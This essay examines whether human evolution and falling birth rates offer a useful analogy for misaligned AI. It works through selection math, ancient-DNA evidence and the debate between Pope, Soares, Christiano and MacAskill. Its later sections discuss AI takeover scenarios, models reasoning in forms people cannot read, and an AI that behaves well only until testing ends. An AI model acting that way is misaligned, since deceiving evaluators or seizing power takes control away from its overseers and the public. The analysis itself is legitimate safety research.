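TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that reach large totals. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* reproduces a textbook example in which two genotypes start with ten individuals each. Individuals of one type leave three offspring, and individuals of the other leave four. After seven generations there are about 22,000 of the first type and 164,000 of the second. Both have multiplied, but the first type's share has fallen from 50% to 12% and will keep falling.

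In the thread under Cannell's post, TekhneMakre describes two imaginary genes for which totals and shares move in opposite directions. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, making its carriers reproduce slightly less than others while slightly increasing everyone's reproduction.

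A simple calculation shows what happens to them. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries the gene, and let *s* be the carriers' advantage. If non-carriers leave *W* offspring each, carriers leave *W*(1 + *s*). The share of carriers in the next generation is

*p*′ = *pW*(1 + *s*) / [*pW*(1 + *s*) + (1 − *p*)*W*] = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

Because *W* cancels out, the harm that gene A does to everybody lowers *W* but doesn't affect whether the gene spreads. For gene B, *s* is negative, and the good it does for everybody cancels out too.

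The table uses invented numbers. One offspring per individual keeps the population steady before either gene appears.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' offspring compared with non-carriers' | 5% more | 5% fewer |
| Effect on everybody's offspring if all carry the gene | 30% fewer | 30% more |
| Offspring per individual if all carry the gene | 0.735 | 1.235 |
| What selection does | Raises it from 1% to 50% of the population in about 94 generations | Cuts it from 50% to 1% in about 90 generations |

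Gene A takes over, and the population then shrinks by about a quarter every generation. Gene B disappears, although it would have made the population grow by nearly a quarter. If selection favoured the largest number of gene copies, gene B would have taken over instead.

Cannell replies that a gene like A may destroy the population it lives in, which gives an advantage to populations with defences against such genes. Genomes do contain defences against viruses and other stretches of DNA that copy themselves at their host's expense. But TekhneMakre answers that selection between whole populations is much weaker than selection among genes within a population. TekhneMakre also thinks Cannell is choosing the goal after seeing the result. Any search would count as a success if its most striking result could be declared its goal afterwards.

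Another participant found relative frequency an absurd measure of success, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to all the survivors would get a perfect score. That result sounds absurd only if one expects selection to be good for the species.

Humanity as a whole can't succeed or fail when success is measured by relative frequency, because the shares in its gene pool always add up to 100%. If every couple halved the size of its family, nobody's share would change. If anyone fails by this measure, it is individuals who pass up a chance to increase their share. When other couples have two children, a couple who raise six triple their share of the next generation, and most couples who could afford to do this don't. This is another reason to give more weight to the fact that rich people stopped turning wealth into extra children than to the general fall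 in births.

### Continued existence

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, proposed a much broader measure in 2024. She agrees that if people cared about spreading their genes, families with fifty children would be common today. But she argues that natural selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes that get copied, ideas that people remember and rocks that have come to rest at the bottom of a mountain. She thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time, and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies, though she also sees a large risk that it will destroy itself. She finds humans surprisingly well aligned, by this measure, with the process that made them.

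The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that this is group selection under another name. Group selection is the idea that traits spread because they help a whole group to survive. Gwern replied that selection will happily favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction, as long as their share of the group grows, and that the Price equation contains no term for total existence. This equation describes how the average value of a trait, *z*, changes in one generation:

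Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring and *w̄* is the population's average. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring than others. The second covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those from mutation. Because the equation divides both terms by *w̄*, a change that doubles or halves everyone's number of offspring doesn't affect the result, just as the harm done by gene A didn't.

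Gwern is right about the biology. This doesn't exactly refute Grace, who says she means something wider than biologists do, but it shows that her measure isn't the quantity that shaped human brains. Her measure also offers little comfort about AI. Survival is useful for almost any goal, so people who care about art, money or knowledge will all try to stay alive. An AI that killed its makers and spread through the galaxy would score extremely well on continued existence.

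Humans haven't yet done especially well if success means how long a species lasts. Desmond and Ramsey (2023), in *The Manifold Challenges to Understanding Human Success*, mention that *Homo erectus* lasted about two million years, much longer than our own species has so far, and is now extinct. They argue that biologists can also measure a species' success by its numbers, its geographic range or its dominance over ecosystems, and that different species do best on different measures. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, do very well on numbers and range. Desmond and Ramsey also warn that the word "success" sounds neutral but carries judgments about power and about what is good. The same warning surely applies to calling humans a failure.

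### Whether fitness is a target at all

Sotala thinks it is a mistake to look for evolution's target, because fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. As an example, he imagines breeding peppered moths for a light colour. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, each either light or dark. Of his 100 starting moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all the moths with two light copies, three quarters of the mixed moths, and half of those with two dark copies.

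That leaves 36 light moths, 36 mixed and 8 dark. If each contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, 5,400 of the copies are light and 2,600 are dark. The original moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

The breeder wanted light moths and never thought about fitness. If he had preferred dark moths, they would have had the higher fitness, because whatever he selects has high fitness by definition. Sotala says the fitness calculation is the same when hungry birds do the selecting.

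He adds that what natural selection favours keeps changing. Soot from English factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and light ones came back when the air cleared. Some bacteria gain an advantage by making a toxin and its antidote. Once all their rivals are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. Selection then removes the antidote, and the toxin becomes useful again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, but once every bush has become a tree, they all use energy to grow wood and produce less fruit.

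Sotala argues that humans still have the wants that selection gave them, including the wish for children. He cites a 2022 study in which 78% of people had children or wanted them. He concludes that we should expect an AI to keep to its target at least as well as humans have kept to theirs, because developers can train it toward the same target throughout.

The first commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of his facts but still thinks natural selection is a fair analogy. When a breeder chooses a colour, the choice gives animals of that colour high fitness. But when birds prey on moths, a colour spreads because it helps the moths survive and reproduce, so dark moths spread in a sooty city and light moths in a clean one. Survival and reproduction explain both outcomes, so they describe what selection favours better than any colour does.

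The commenter sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning, especially when AI systems learn by competing with each other. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, might learn a tactic early in training because it beats weak opponents, then drop it once the opponents learn to defend against it. The best tactic changes, but the reward is always for winning. Sotala replies that the bacteria are more like an AlphaGo that gets rewards for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. This comparison seems wrong, because at every stage of the cycle the bacteria that spread are the ones that leave more descendants.

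Sotala is on firmer ground when he separates a weak form of the evolution argument from a strong one. The weak form is that when conditions change, a mind's goals may lead, to some unknown extent, to results its training never favoured. He accepts this but rejects the strong form, that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable. His critic thinks the weak form is enough to cause alarm. Old desires can produce very new behaviour. For thousands of years, compassion and the fear of death did little to stop smallpox, and then people learned how to eradicate it. But we can't tell from the weak form how large the change in an AI's behaviour will be, and developers need to know that.

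TekhneMakre eventually gave up part of the original claim as well. In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre concedes that evolution has no utility function (a ranking of possible futures that it plans by), so it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it. TekhneMakre proposes calling them "selection-misaligned" instead, meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced an agent that pursues another. "Values-misaligned" would describe an agent whose goals override those of the agent that made it. AI developers could face both problems because, unlike evolution, they have values that an agent could override.

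*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) also accepts a minimal version of the argument, that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the selection criterion, but it rejects nearly everything people build on it. It disputes the idea that evolution's "goal" is to make as many copies as possible of a certain molecule. Human red blood cells discard their nuclei, along with the DNA inside. An animal could easily pack extra copies of its genome into every cell, but this would not give it more offspring. Selection favours traits that offspring inherit, whatever material carries them. The essay concludes that people who want the future to contain many people like themselves want roughly what selection favours, so it calls humans "somewhat" aligned.

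This correction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether humans would count as a failure if they replaced DNA with something else. One of Cannell's commenters points out that evolution so far is equally consistent with rewarding copies only in DNA molecules, rewarding copies in either DNA or accurate computer simulations, and many other standards. People who uploaded their minds to computers might score well by some of these standards and zero by others. We can't determine from the past which standard is the real one, because they have all given the same results until now.

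### What individuals want

A stricter test is whether people want fitness for its own sake. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes creatures who would, and no known society lives as they do. These creatures would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they wouldn't bother with sex with birth control. Grandmothers would babysit until they used more resources than they contributed, and then kill themselves.

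In the discussion under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Ben Pace notes that a woman can bear about 50 children at most but has hundreds of thousands of eggs. He suspects that she could have 50 to 100 children by paying other women to carry them, and that a few women might have tens of thousands. He argues that people who cared only about fitness would have started doing this as soon as it was medically possible. Shoshannah Tekofsky replies that a woman who tried it would face a public backlash that could also harm her children's prospects. Tekofsky knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. Tekofsky considers humans mediocre fitness maximizers whose surroundings are changing unusually fast.

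Fear of a backlash doesn't explain why so few men want to donate sperm, since donating is cheap and respectable. Cannell mentions men who have gone to great lengths to do it, some committing serious crimes, but they are rare. Rob Bensinger suggests an even better test, which is to ask whether parents would make their children poorer or less happy if that led to more descendants. Someone who cared only about fitness would at least be tempted. Most parents would be horrified, which suggests that they love their children for their own sake, not as a way to spread their genes.

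Cannell thinks this standard is unfair. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and can't calculate how each decision will affect its genes, so simpler desires promote fitness better. He argues that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness about as explicitly as anyone could. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that no genome could reliably give every adult such an abstract goal, whatever their upbringing.

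These are good reasons not to blame evolution for poor design, but they don't show that people want genetic fitness. Anyone can work out that a sperm donor may have more children than other men, yet most men aren't interested in donating.

### From human motives to AI

Soares needs only this modest conclusion for his first claim, that people trade fitness off against other things. His second claim is that an AI as loosely attached to human good as people are to fitness would lead to a bad future. To support it, he asks what parents would do if their children could move from biological bodies to silicon. They would presumably still love the children, although the genes were gone. Loving one's children and spreading one's genes have nearly always gone together, but enough technology could separate them completely. Soares expects an AI's goals to diverge from human good in the same way, because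 small differences between two goals tend to become large when someone pursues one of them to an extreme.

He grants that evolution can't want anything, but says this doesn't make the situation any better. An AI might decide that human wishes are too muddled to count as clear goals, and might not care about them even if they were clear.

The second claim is a forecast, and human history so far gives it only limited support. People care about fitness only partly and indirectly, yet they have spread human genes across the world. Soares can reply that people still need bodies, and that the real test will come when they don't. This worry is reasonable, but it comes from his theory about extreme goals rather than from anything that has happened to human genes.

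Cannell's optimism also has a gap, because it depends on many AI systems whose errors average out. He compares one AI taking over the world to a single medieval person gaining the magic to remake everything. He gives a 50 to 90% chance that the world this person made would still score reasonably well on fitness, which leaves a 10 to 50% chance that it wouldn't. He agrees that this risk is high.

Relative frequency is the best measure of decoupling, because differences in reproduction change the shares of different genes in the population. By that measure, people's behaviour now partly departs from what selection favoured. Cannell's count is relevant to a separate question, whether the result has been a disaster for human genes, and so far it clearly hasn't.

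| Yardstick | Verdict on humans | Main problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene copies | A huge success so far | Selection can favour genes that reduce the total |
| Relative frequency | Many individuals pass up chances to raise their share; humanity as a whole has no score | A gene can score perfectly while its species dies out |
| Individual motives | Almost nobody wants fitness for its own sake | Ancestral brains could hardly have represented such a goal |
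| Species survival | Passing so far, but *Homo erectus* lasted much longer | Survival serves almost any goal, so it reveals little about motives |

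## Whether natural selection stopped correcting humans

If genes even slightly influence whether a couple raises six children or two, the wish for a large family will be slightly more common in the next generation. Natural selection should therefore slowly reverse the shift to small families, as the descendants of people who have many children replace everyone else.

Whether natural selection stopped correcting humans matters for the comparison with AI because Sotala expects developers to keep training a model toward the same target. If people drifted away from fitness only after selection stopped correcting them, continued training might be enough to prevent a similar drift in AI. If selection never stopped but was too slow, continued training will help only if it works fast enough.

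### What selection needs

Natural selection requires differences in how many surviving children people have, and children must inherit some of what caused those differences. In rich countries almost every child now survives, so child survival contributes very little to the differences, but people still vary greatly in how many children they have. If births were distributed randomly among women, with an average of two each (a Poisson distribution), about 14% of women would have no children and another 14% would have four or more. Those large families would supply nearly a third of the next generation.

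Children also tend to resemble their parents in family size. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969. Those with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of the group but had 15.1% of its children by the end of 1994. Everyone in the group was still under 27 then, so some of the gap may have closed later, when people from smaller families started having children.

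Selection may have weakened on traits that affect how easily people conceive. If a couple want only two children, taking a year rather than two months to conceive each one hardly affects how many they have, so mutations that make conception a little harder no longer leave them with many fewer descendants. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that this has already begun to reduce people's biological capacity to have children. Even if they are right, selection can act more strongly than before on other traits, such as how much people want children and how early they start having them.

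### Selection over the last 10,000 years

The best evidence about recent human evolution comes from ancient DNA. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. A genetic variant can become common in a region just because its carriers moved there. To allow for this, the researchers predicted how common each variant would be from how closely all these people were related, then tested whether knowing when a person lived improved the prediction.

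They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant consistently more or less common. Earlier studies of this kind had each found at most 21. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, which is roughly the reproductive advantage or disadvantage that went with a variant. Selection of about that strength reduced a variant linked to straight hair and male baldness from a frequency of around 50% to around 20% over 7,000 years. One of the fastest changes was in the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, which rose from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years.

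Cultural change seems to have strengthened natural selection on humans. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, and Akbari and colleagues suggest new diets, larger populations and life alongside livestock as possible reasons. Selection also changed direction when conditions changed. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common.

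Directional selection, which steadily makes a variant more common or less common, accounts for only about 2% of the changes in variants' frequency. Migration, chance and other kinds of selection account for the rest. The researchers also tracked polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. The score that predicts years of schooling today rose by 0.63 standard deviations per 10,000 years. But nobody went to school for most of that time, so we can't tell from the score which trait selection favoured.

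The study also covers only one part of the world. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested DNA from 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and identified 31 clear signals of selection. The evidence for recent selection therefore comes from more than one study and more than one method, though it is still much thinner outside Europe.

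### Selection since families became small

Most of the ancient DNA is far older than the fertility transition, so it can't show whether selection continued after people began having smaller families. Iceland provides a more recent test. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) compared the family sizes of 109,120 Icelanders with their polygenic scores for education. People with higher scores had fewer children, mainly because they had them later. The effect was stronger in women, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how much education people had received, so time spent studying can't be the whole explanation.

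Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or one standard deviation in 1,000 years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and the full influence could be falling two or three times as fast. Akbari and colleagues found a long-term rise in a similar score, about 16 times slower than the measured fall in Iceland. The two scores aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that selection has faded away in a rich modern country.

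Kari Stefansson, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in a press statement reported by ZME Science that education levels had been rising for decades despite this selection, because society controls the school system. A few decades of policy easily outweighed a genetic change that would take centuries to become large.

More direct evidence comes from genes linked to family size. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (Mathieson et al., 2023) studied 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome associated with how many children people had or whether they had any. Several are also linked to the timing of puberty, first birth and menopause, or to endometriosis, so reproductive biology still affects family size even among people who can use contraception. Some variants in one gene, *ARHGAP27*, are associated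 with more children but a shorter reproductive lifespan. Another variant, near the genes *FADS1* and *FADS2*, has been under selection for thousands of years and still is.

Together, the list of locations in the genome and the Icelandic results make it very hard to defend the claim that selection stopped. However, the number of children is only part of fitness, and the list doesn't show how fast selection is working.

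### How fast selection could undo the fall in births

Breeders of plants and animals use a simple formula, called the breeder's equation, to predict how fast selection will change a trait:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the whole population and the average of the parents, with each parent counted once for every child. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. (The symbol already includes the square, so a heritability of 0.2 goes into the formula as 0.2.)

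When the trait is family size, *S* depends only on how unequal families are, and equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. Suppose one woman has one child and another has three. The women average two children each, but three of the four children have a mother with three, so the average across the children is 2.5. *S* is the difference, 0.5. *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl 2020) uses the same ratio to calculate how much large families push up the next generation's fertility.

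If women in a population have two children on average, with a variance of two, *S* is 1. With a heritability of 0.2, average fertility then rises by 0.2 children per generation. At that rate, reversing a fall from six children to two takes 20 generations, or about 500 years. With a heritability of 0.1, it takes 40 generations, or about 1,000 years.

Most of the studies that Collins and Page review put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4 in countries that have completed the fertility transition. Many of these studies compare twins. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015) warn in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* that twin and family studies rest on problematic assumptions, so a lower figure is also worth including.

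| Heritability | Extra children per generation | Generations to undo a fall of four | Years | Correction ratio if the fall took three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 1,000 | 13.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 333 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 250 | 3.3 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. They assume that every child is equally likely to survive and have children, and that nothing in the culture changes for centuries. They also assume that variance rises with average family size, which keeps *S* at 1. If the variance stayed at two, *S* would shrink as families grew, and the recovery at a heritability of 0.2 would take about 40 generations instead of 20.

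Heritability can change too. In Danish twin data, it went from nearly zero before the fertility transition to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 for women during it. This makes sense if selection had already used up most of the genetic variation that affected family size under the old conditions. Once couples had new choices, other genetic differences began to matter, for example in how much people like children or how carefully they plan. Another large change in conditions could raise heritability again or lower it. In France, the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes, whatever its cause, fell by half between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*

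Vogl's data from 40 developing countries allow a rough check. He measured how much the over-representation of women from large families raised average fertility. In populations averaging fewer than three children per woman, the effect was about 4%, or at most 0.12 children. That is close to the table's figure for a heritability of 0.1. Daughters also learn about family life from their mothers, so genes may explain only part of this small effect.

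### The correction ratio

The last column of the table shows the correction ratio, which is the time the outer loop needs to undo a change in behaviour divided by the time the change took. If fertility falls by four children over three generations and heritability is 0.2, the ratio is 20/3, or about 6.7.

A ratio below 1 means the outer loop could have kept up with the change. Suppose a habit that led people to have fewer children had spread over 1,000 generations, and selection could undo it in 20. The ratio would be 0.02, and the habit would probably never have become common, because selection would have removed it as it spread. At a ratio of 6.7, selection would have added back only about 0.6 of the four lost children during the three generations of the fall.

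A higher heritability would not have changed this, because even at 1, the maximum, recovery would take four generations, longer than the fall itself. In places where births fell below replacement within one or two generations, as *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* reports, recovery would take even longer relative to the fall. Selection could have kept pace only if families had varied far more in size.

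Vogl's research also suggests that selection put the least upward pressure on family size when births were starting to fall. Before the transition, better-off parents had more children. Those children then got more education and were among the first to want small families. As a result, in many of the countries he studied, women from large families had fewer children than other women when the decline began. Because large families supplied more of the next generation, this helped births to fall for a generation or so. Later, women from large families again tended to have more children, and the upward pressure returned.

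There is a little truth in the claim that the signal stopped, at least at the beginning of the transition. Parents still differed in how many children they had, but for a while those differences did not carry over to the next generation in the usual way. Vogl's data can't show how much of this was genetic.

The ratio measures only how many children people have, not why they have them. Selection could bring back large families by favouring people who start younger or enjoy babies more. These people would have no more interest in spreading their genes than their ancestors did. Their behaviour would increase fitness in present conditions, but could again stop doing so when conditions changed.

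### Will large families return?

Some researchers think that selection will eventually reverse the decline in fertility. *What if fertility decline is not permanent?* (Burger and DeLong, 2016) criticizes demographers for assuming that low fertility is irreversible, since genes influence family size to some extent and people respond to their surroundings. Collins and Page used this idea to make a forecast. The United Nations' projections assumed that fertility in countries past the transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that average with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and 30-year generations.

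They projected world fertility of 2.21 children per woman in 2095–2100 with heritability, compared with 1.82 without it. For Europe the figures were 2.46 and 1.83, and for North America 2.67 and 1.85. By the end of the century, world population would reach 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and would still be growing.

So far, fertility has fallen instead. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, a 2012 paper by Jason Collins and Oliver Richards, proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a lasting recovery to above replacement. But American fertility has dropped from about 2.1 children per woman in the mid-2000s to about 1.6, according to the Institute for Family Studies. That drop took less than a generation and would cancel two and a half generations of selection at a heritability of 0.2. World fertility, at about 2.25, is already close to what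 Collins and Page expected in 2100.

None of this refutes the breeder's equation, which predicts only an upward push on fertility, but it does show how easily culture can outweigh that push. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that on Collins and Page's model, fertility should always be rising once a country has completed the demographic transition. In rich countries, it has mostly fallen over the past half century.

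Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, explain how this can continue. In their model, a new lifestyle with few children spreads among the people it appeals to. Those who still prefer large families leave more descendants, and fertility recovers. But if new lifestyles keep arriving, each can attract some of the people who resisted the one before, and fertility can stay low because selection is always adapting people to earlier lifestyles.

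Collins and Page accept that this could happen but doubt that culture will produce many more surprises. They argue that people in rich countries already have nearly complete control over their fertility, and that women work almost as much as men. Anything that lowered births further would have to differ from what the growing, high-fertility part of the population has already resisted. They give the example of virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people spend time together. This is a reasonable argument about the very long run, but the recent American decline suggests that new cultural changes can still reduce births.

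Culture can also take children out of high-fertility groups. Arenberg and colleagues use a model that counts only women and has a high-fertility and a low-fertility group. Suppose that each woman in the first group has *F* daughters and that a share *p* of them stay. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

*pF* < 1

For example, a group whose women average four children, two of them daughters, grows only if it keeps more than half of its children. If it keeps only 45%, it shrinks by a tenth every generation despite its large families.

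People joining a high-fertility group from outside don't always stop it from shrinking. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters stay in the group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and 25% of those switch to the high-fertility group. The population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women but still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. Daughters resemble their mothers quite strongly in this example, so resemblance alone can't guarantee a recovery.

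High-fertility groups are also having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues compared births by age 30 in 48 mostly poorer countries, between women born in the early 1950s and those born later, up to 1989. Births fell in all but two countries. In India, they fell in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

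The simplest version of this model probably underestimates selection because it keeps *p* fixed. The daughters who leave a strict religious community are likely to be those least suited to its way of life. If temperament is partly genetic, each generation that remains should be a little more likely to stay than the last, until *pF* rises above 1. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a group with large families and few departures could still emerge.

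Such a group could eventually make large families common again, but it would have to keep its customs for centuries. A community of 100,000 people that grew by half every generation would need 28 generations, or about 700 years, to reach eight billion. Each generation would have to turn down whatever the rest of the world had invented since their parents were young.

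## Whether AI training shares the conditions that mattered

Natural selection would need centuries to bring large families back, but a developer who finds that an AI model has learned an unwanted behaviour can start retraining it within days. Critics of the argument from human evolution think differences like this make human history a poor guide to AI, and Quintin Pope thinks it is no guide at all.

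These critics don't necessarily think AI is safe. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) writes that powerful AI systems may well deliberately and permanently take power away from humanity, but he considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training them.

### Pope's three conditions

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) lists three things a developer would have to do for an AI to repeat the human case for the same reasons.

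- **Build an inner learner whose own training signal leaves out what the developer wants.** In humans the inner learner is the brain. It learns from prediction errors and from rewards such as pleasure and pain, and none of these refers to genetic fitness.
- **Give the inner learner about a billion times more optimization than the outer loop.** This is roughly Pope's estimate of how many times a brain updates itself in one generation of selection.
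- **Let the inner learner run with no supervision.** Selection doesn't step in during a childhood to correct a child who is learning habits that will leave her without descendants.

Pope compares this to a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may have their own problems with fires, but they would learn nothing useful from EVO-Inc.'s crash reports. They might even put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop shrapnel, which would not fix a leaking fuel tank.

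He also thinks developers would avoid such a design even if they cared only about ability, because it wastes computing power. They get better results from one large training run than from millions of small ones that they delete. One method that did use an inner and an outer loop spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop, which is far less than a billion times more. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

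Models that reason at length before answering may have changed this. One reader asked Pope's side whether very long chains of reasoning now meet the three conditions. They could come close in number of steps. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in each attempt at a problem, and training adjusts its parameters after every 1,000 attempts. The model takes 100 million steps per adjustment, about a tenth of Pope's figure for the brain.

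But reasoning steps aren't learning steps, since the model's parameters stay fixed while it reasons. Another reader pointed out that training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts. The same reader added that a model starts each problem with everything it has learned about human values, while a newborn starts with almost nothing. This reader also expected models to come to reason in a form that people can't read, which would make the first of these two differences matter less.

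Pope's conditions explain the growth of human know-how better than they explain small families. If the billionfold imbalance had caused the break with fitness, births should have fallen first where know-how was growing fastest, but they fell in poor France long before they did in industrial England. The break itself depended more on other conditions. People had wants other than fitness and could learn new ones from each other, and selection took a long time to respond.

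### A new training run

Pope also argues that modern humans are a fresh training run on new data, because humans never stop learning. A child born today has much the same brain as a child born in the Stone Age, but it learns from different food, stories and people. People often describe the human case instead as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then used in another, like the maze agent that learned with red doors and later met blue ones. But two runs of one program on different data will often behave differently, and we can learn little from this about how a system that has finished training behaves when its surroundings change.

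The argument works well for learned values, such as a preference for small families, because each generation learns from different data. It works less well for adults who are given a new option. An American woman born in 1935 grew up without the pill and was 25 when regulators approved it. If she used it to avoid another pregnancy, she was acting on wants she already had.

A model's parameters ordinarily stay the same after release, so a released model in an unfamiliar situation is a clearer case of training in one environment and use in another than any human is. If Pope is right, we can't use human history to predict how badly such a model will behave. That is a reason to study models instead, but it doesn't imply that they will behave well.

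Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doesn't find the argument comforting either. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he says that on this view a mind's goals depend heavily on the details of its data and training, which developers will keep changing as they build more capable models. Pope was baffled by this objection because he can't see where else a model's goals could come from.

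They may be closer than they sound. If data determine values, who chooses the data matters a great deal. Developers choose most of what a model learns from, whereas nobody chose what French villagers would hear about family size in 1760. Pope himself worries more about AIs that continually refine their own training data than about AIs that improve the design of models, because he thinks today's models get their values much more from data than from design. He considers the risk manageable, though he says the long-term effects of training new models on the outputs of older ones are hard to predict.

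### Developers can keep correcting

The most common objection to the evolution argument is that a developer could build a learner with goals of its own and still keep its behaviour in line by watching for problems and retraining. Selection couldn't act against the use of a new contraceptive until people were using it, and then it needed many generations. Developers, by contrast, can put a model in an invented situation, see what it does, add similar cases to its training, and test it again before releasing it.

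Christiano thinks the most important difference between natural selection and machine learning is that people can shape training deliberately. The philosopher William MacAskill expands on this in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says developers will be trying to build models that keep pursuing the intended goals in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would go on maximizing fitness in such conditions. Developers can watch a model in a wide range of environments, including some designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can adjust a single mind throughout its training instead of choosing between whole genomes, and can partly see what is happening inside it. They can also train models not to want power or copies of themselves, whereas evolution strongly selected for the urge to reproduce.

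MacAskill is more optimistic than many people in AI safety, but he is still concerned. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says he has put the risk from AI at 1 to 10%, depending on what is counted. He supports using many measures at once, including ways to slow a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

Selection did have a chance to act on some kinds of birth control, which somewhat weakens the contrast with evolution. Withdrawal was thousands of years old when French births fell. If couples had often used it to keep their families very small, selection could have favoured people who disliked doing so. Apparently they didn't do this often enough for selection to have much effect. A model's training could have the same weakness if it includes a dangerous option but the model hardly ever takes it.

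Developers also have a problem that selection doesn't. Selection acts whether or not anyone notices a change, but developers have to notice it first. The correction ratio can include this delay. If *D* is the time until developers notice, *T* is the time they need to retrain the model, and *C* is the time the change took, the ratio is

(*D* + *T*)/*C*

Suppose a model's behaviour gets worse over 30 days. If developers notice 10 days after that and need five days to retrain it, the ratio is 15/30, or 0.5, so they can keep up. If they take a year to notice, the ratio is 370/30, or about 12, even though retraining still takes five days. That is worse than the 6.7 calculated for human fertility at a heritability of 0.2. The objection therefore depends on developers noticing the problem in time as well as retraining quickly.

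Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this second half. They write that if every complication appeared early and were easy to fix, they would warn only against letting fools build superintelligence. One of their defenders reads the book as using evolution only to show that the link between training and wants is complicated. The stronger conclusion depends on further claims, for example that some complications appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, reflected on itself, or built other AIs. If that reading is right, MacAskill's list challenges the claim that developers can't find or fix the complications, but it doesn't refute the book's use of evolution.

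A commenter replying to MacAskill argues that we can't test how an AI would behave in the environments that matter most. An assistant that answers questions has few options, but an AI that could run its own factories and defeat its makers would have a vast number. The commenter compares testing for that situation to testing what a man would do as emperor of the galaxy. Giving him one battalion at a time wouldn't recreate the emperor's position, and he wouldn't believe examiners who told him he was already emperor.

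This is a serious difficulty for any test of whether an AI would take over when it could, but it doesn't apply equally to every failure. If a general steals from his first battalion, his examiners can learn something about him before he commands an army, and developers can learn from an AI's smaller misbehaviour too. The reply is strongest for an AI that understands what its examiners are looking for and has a reason to behave until the test is over.

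### Is training more like breeding animals?

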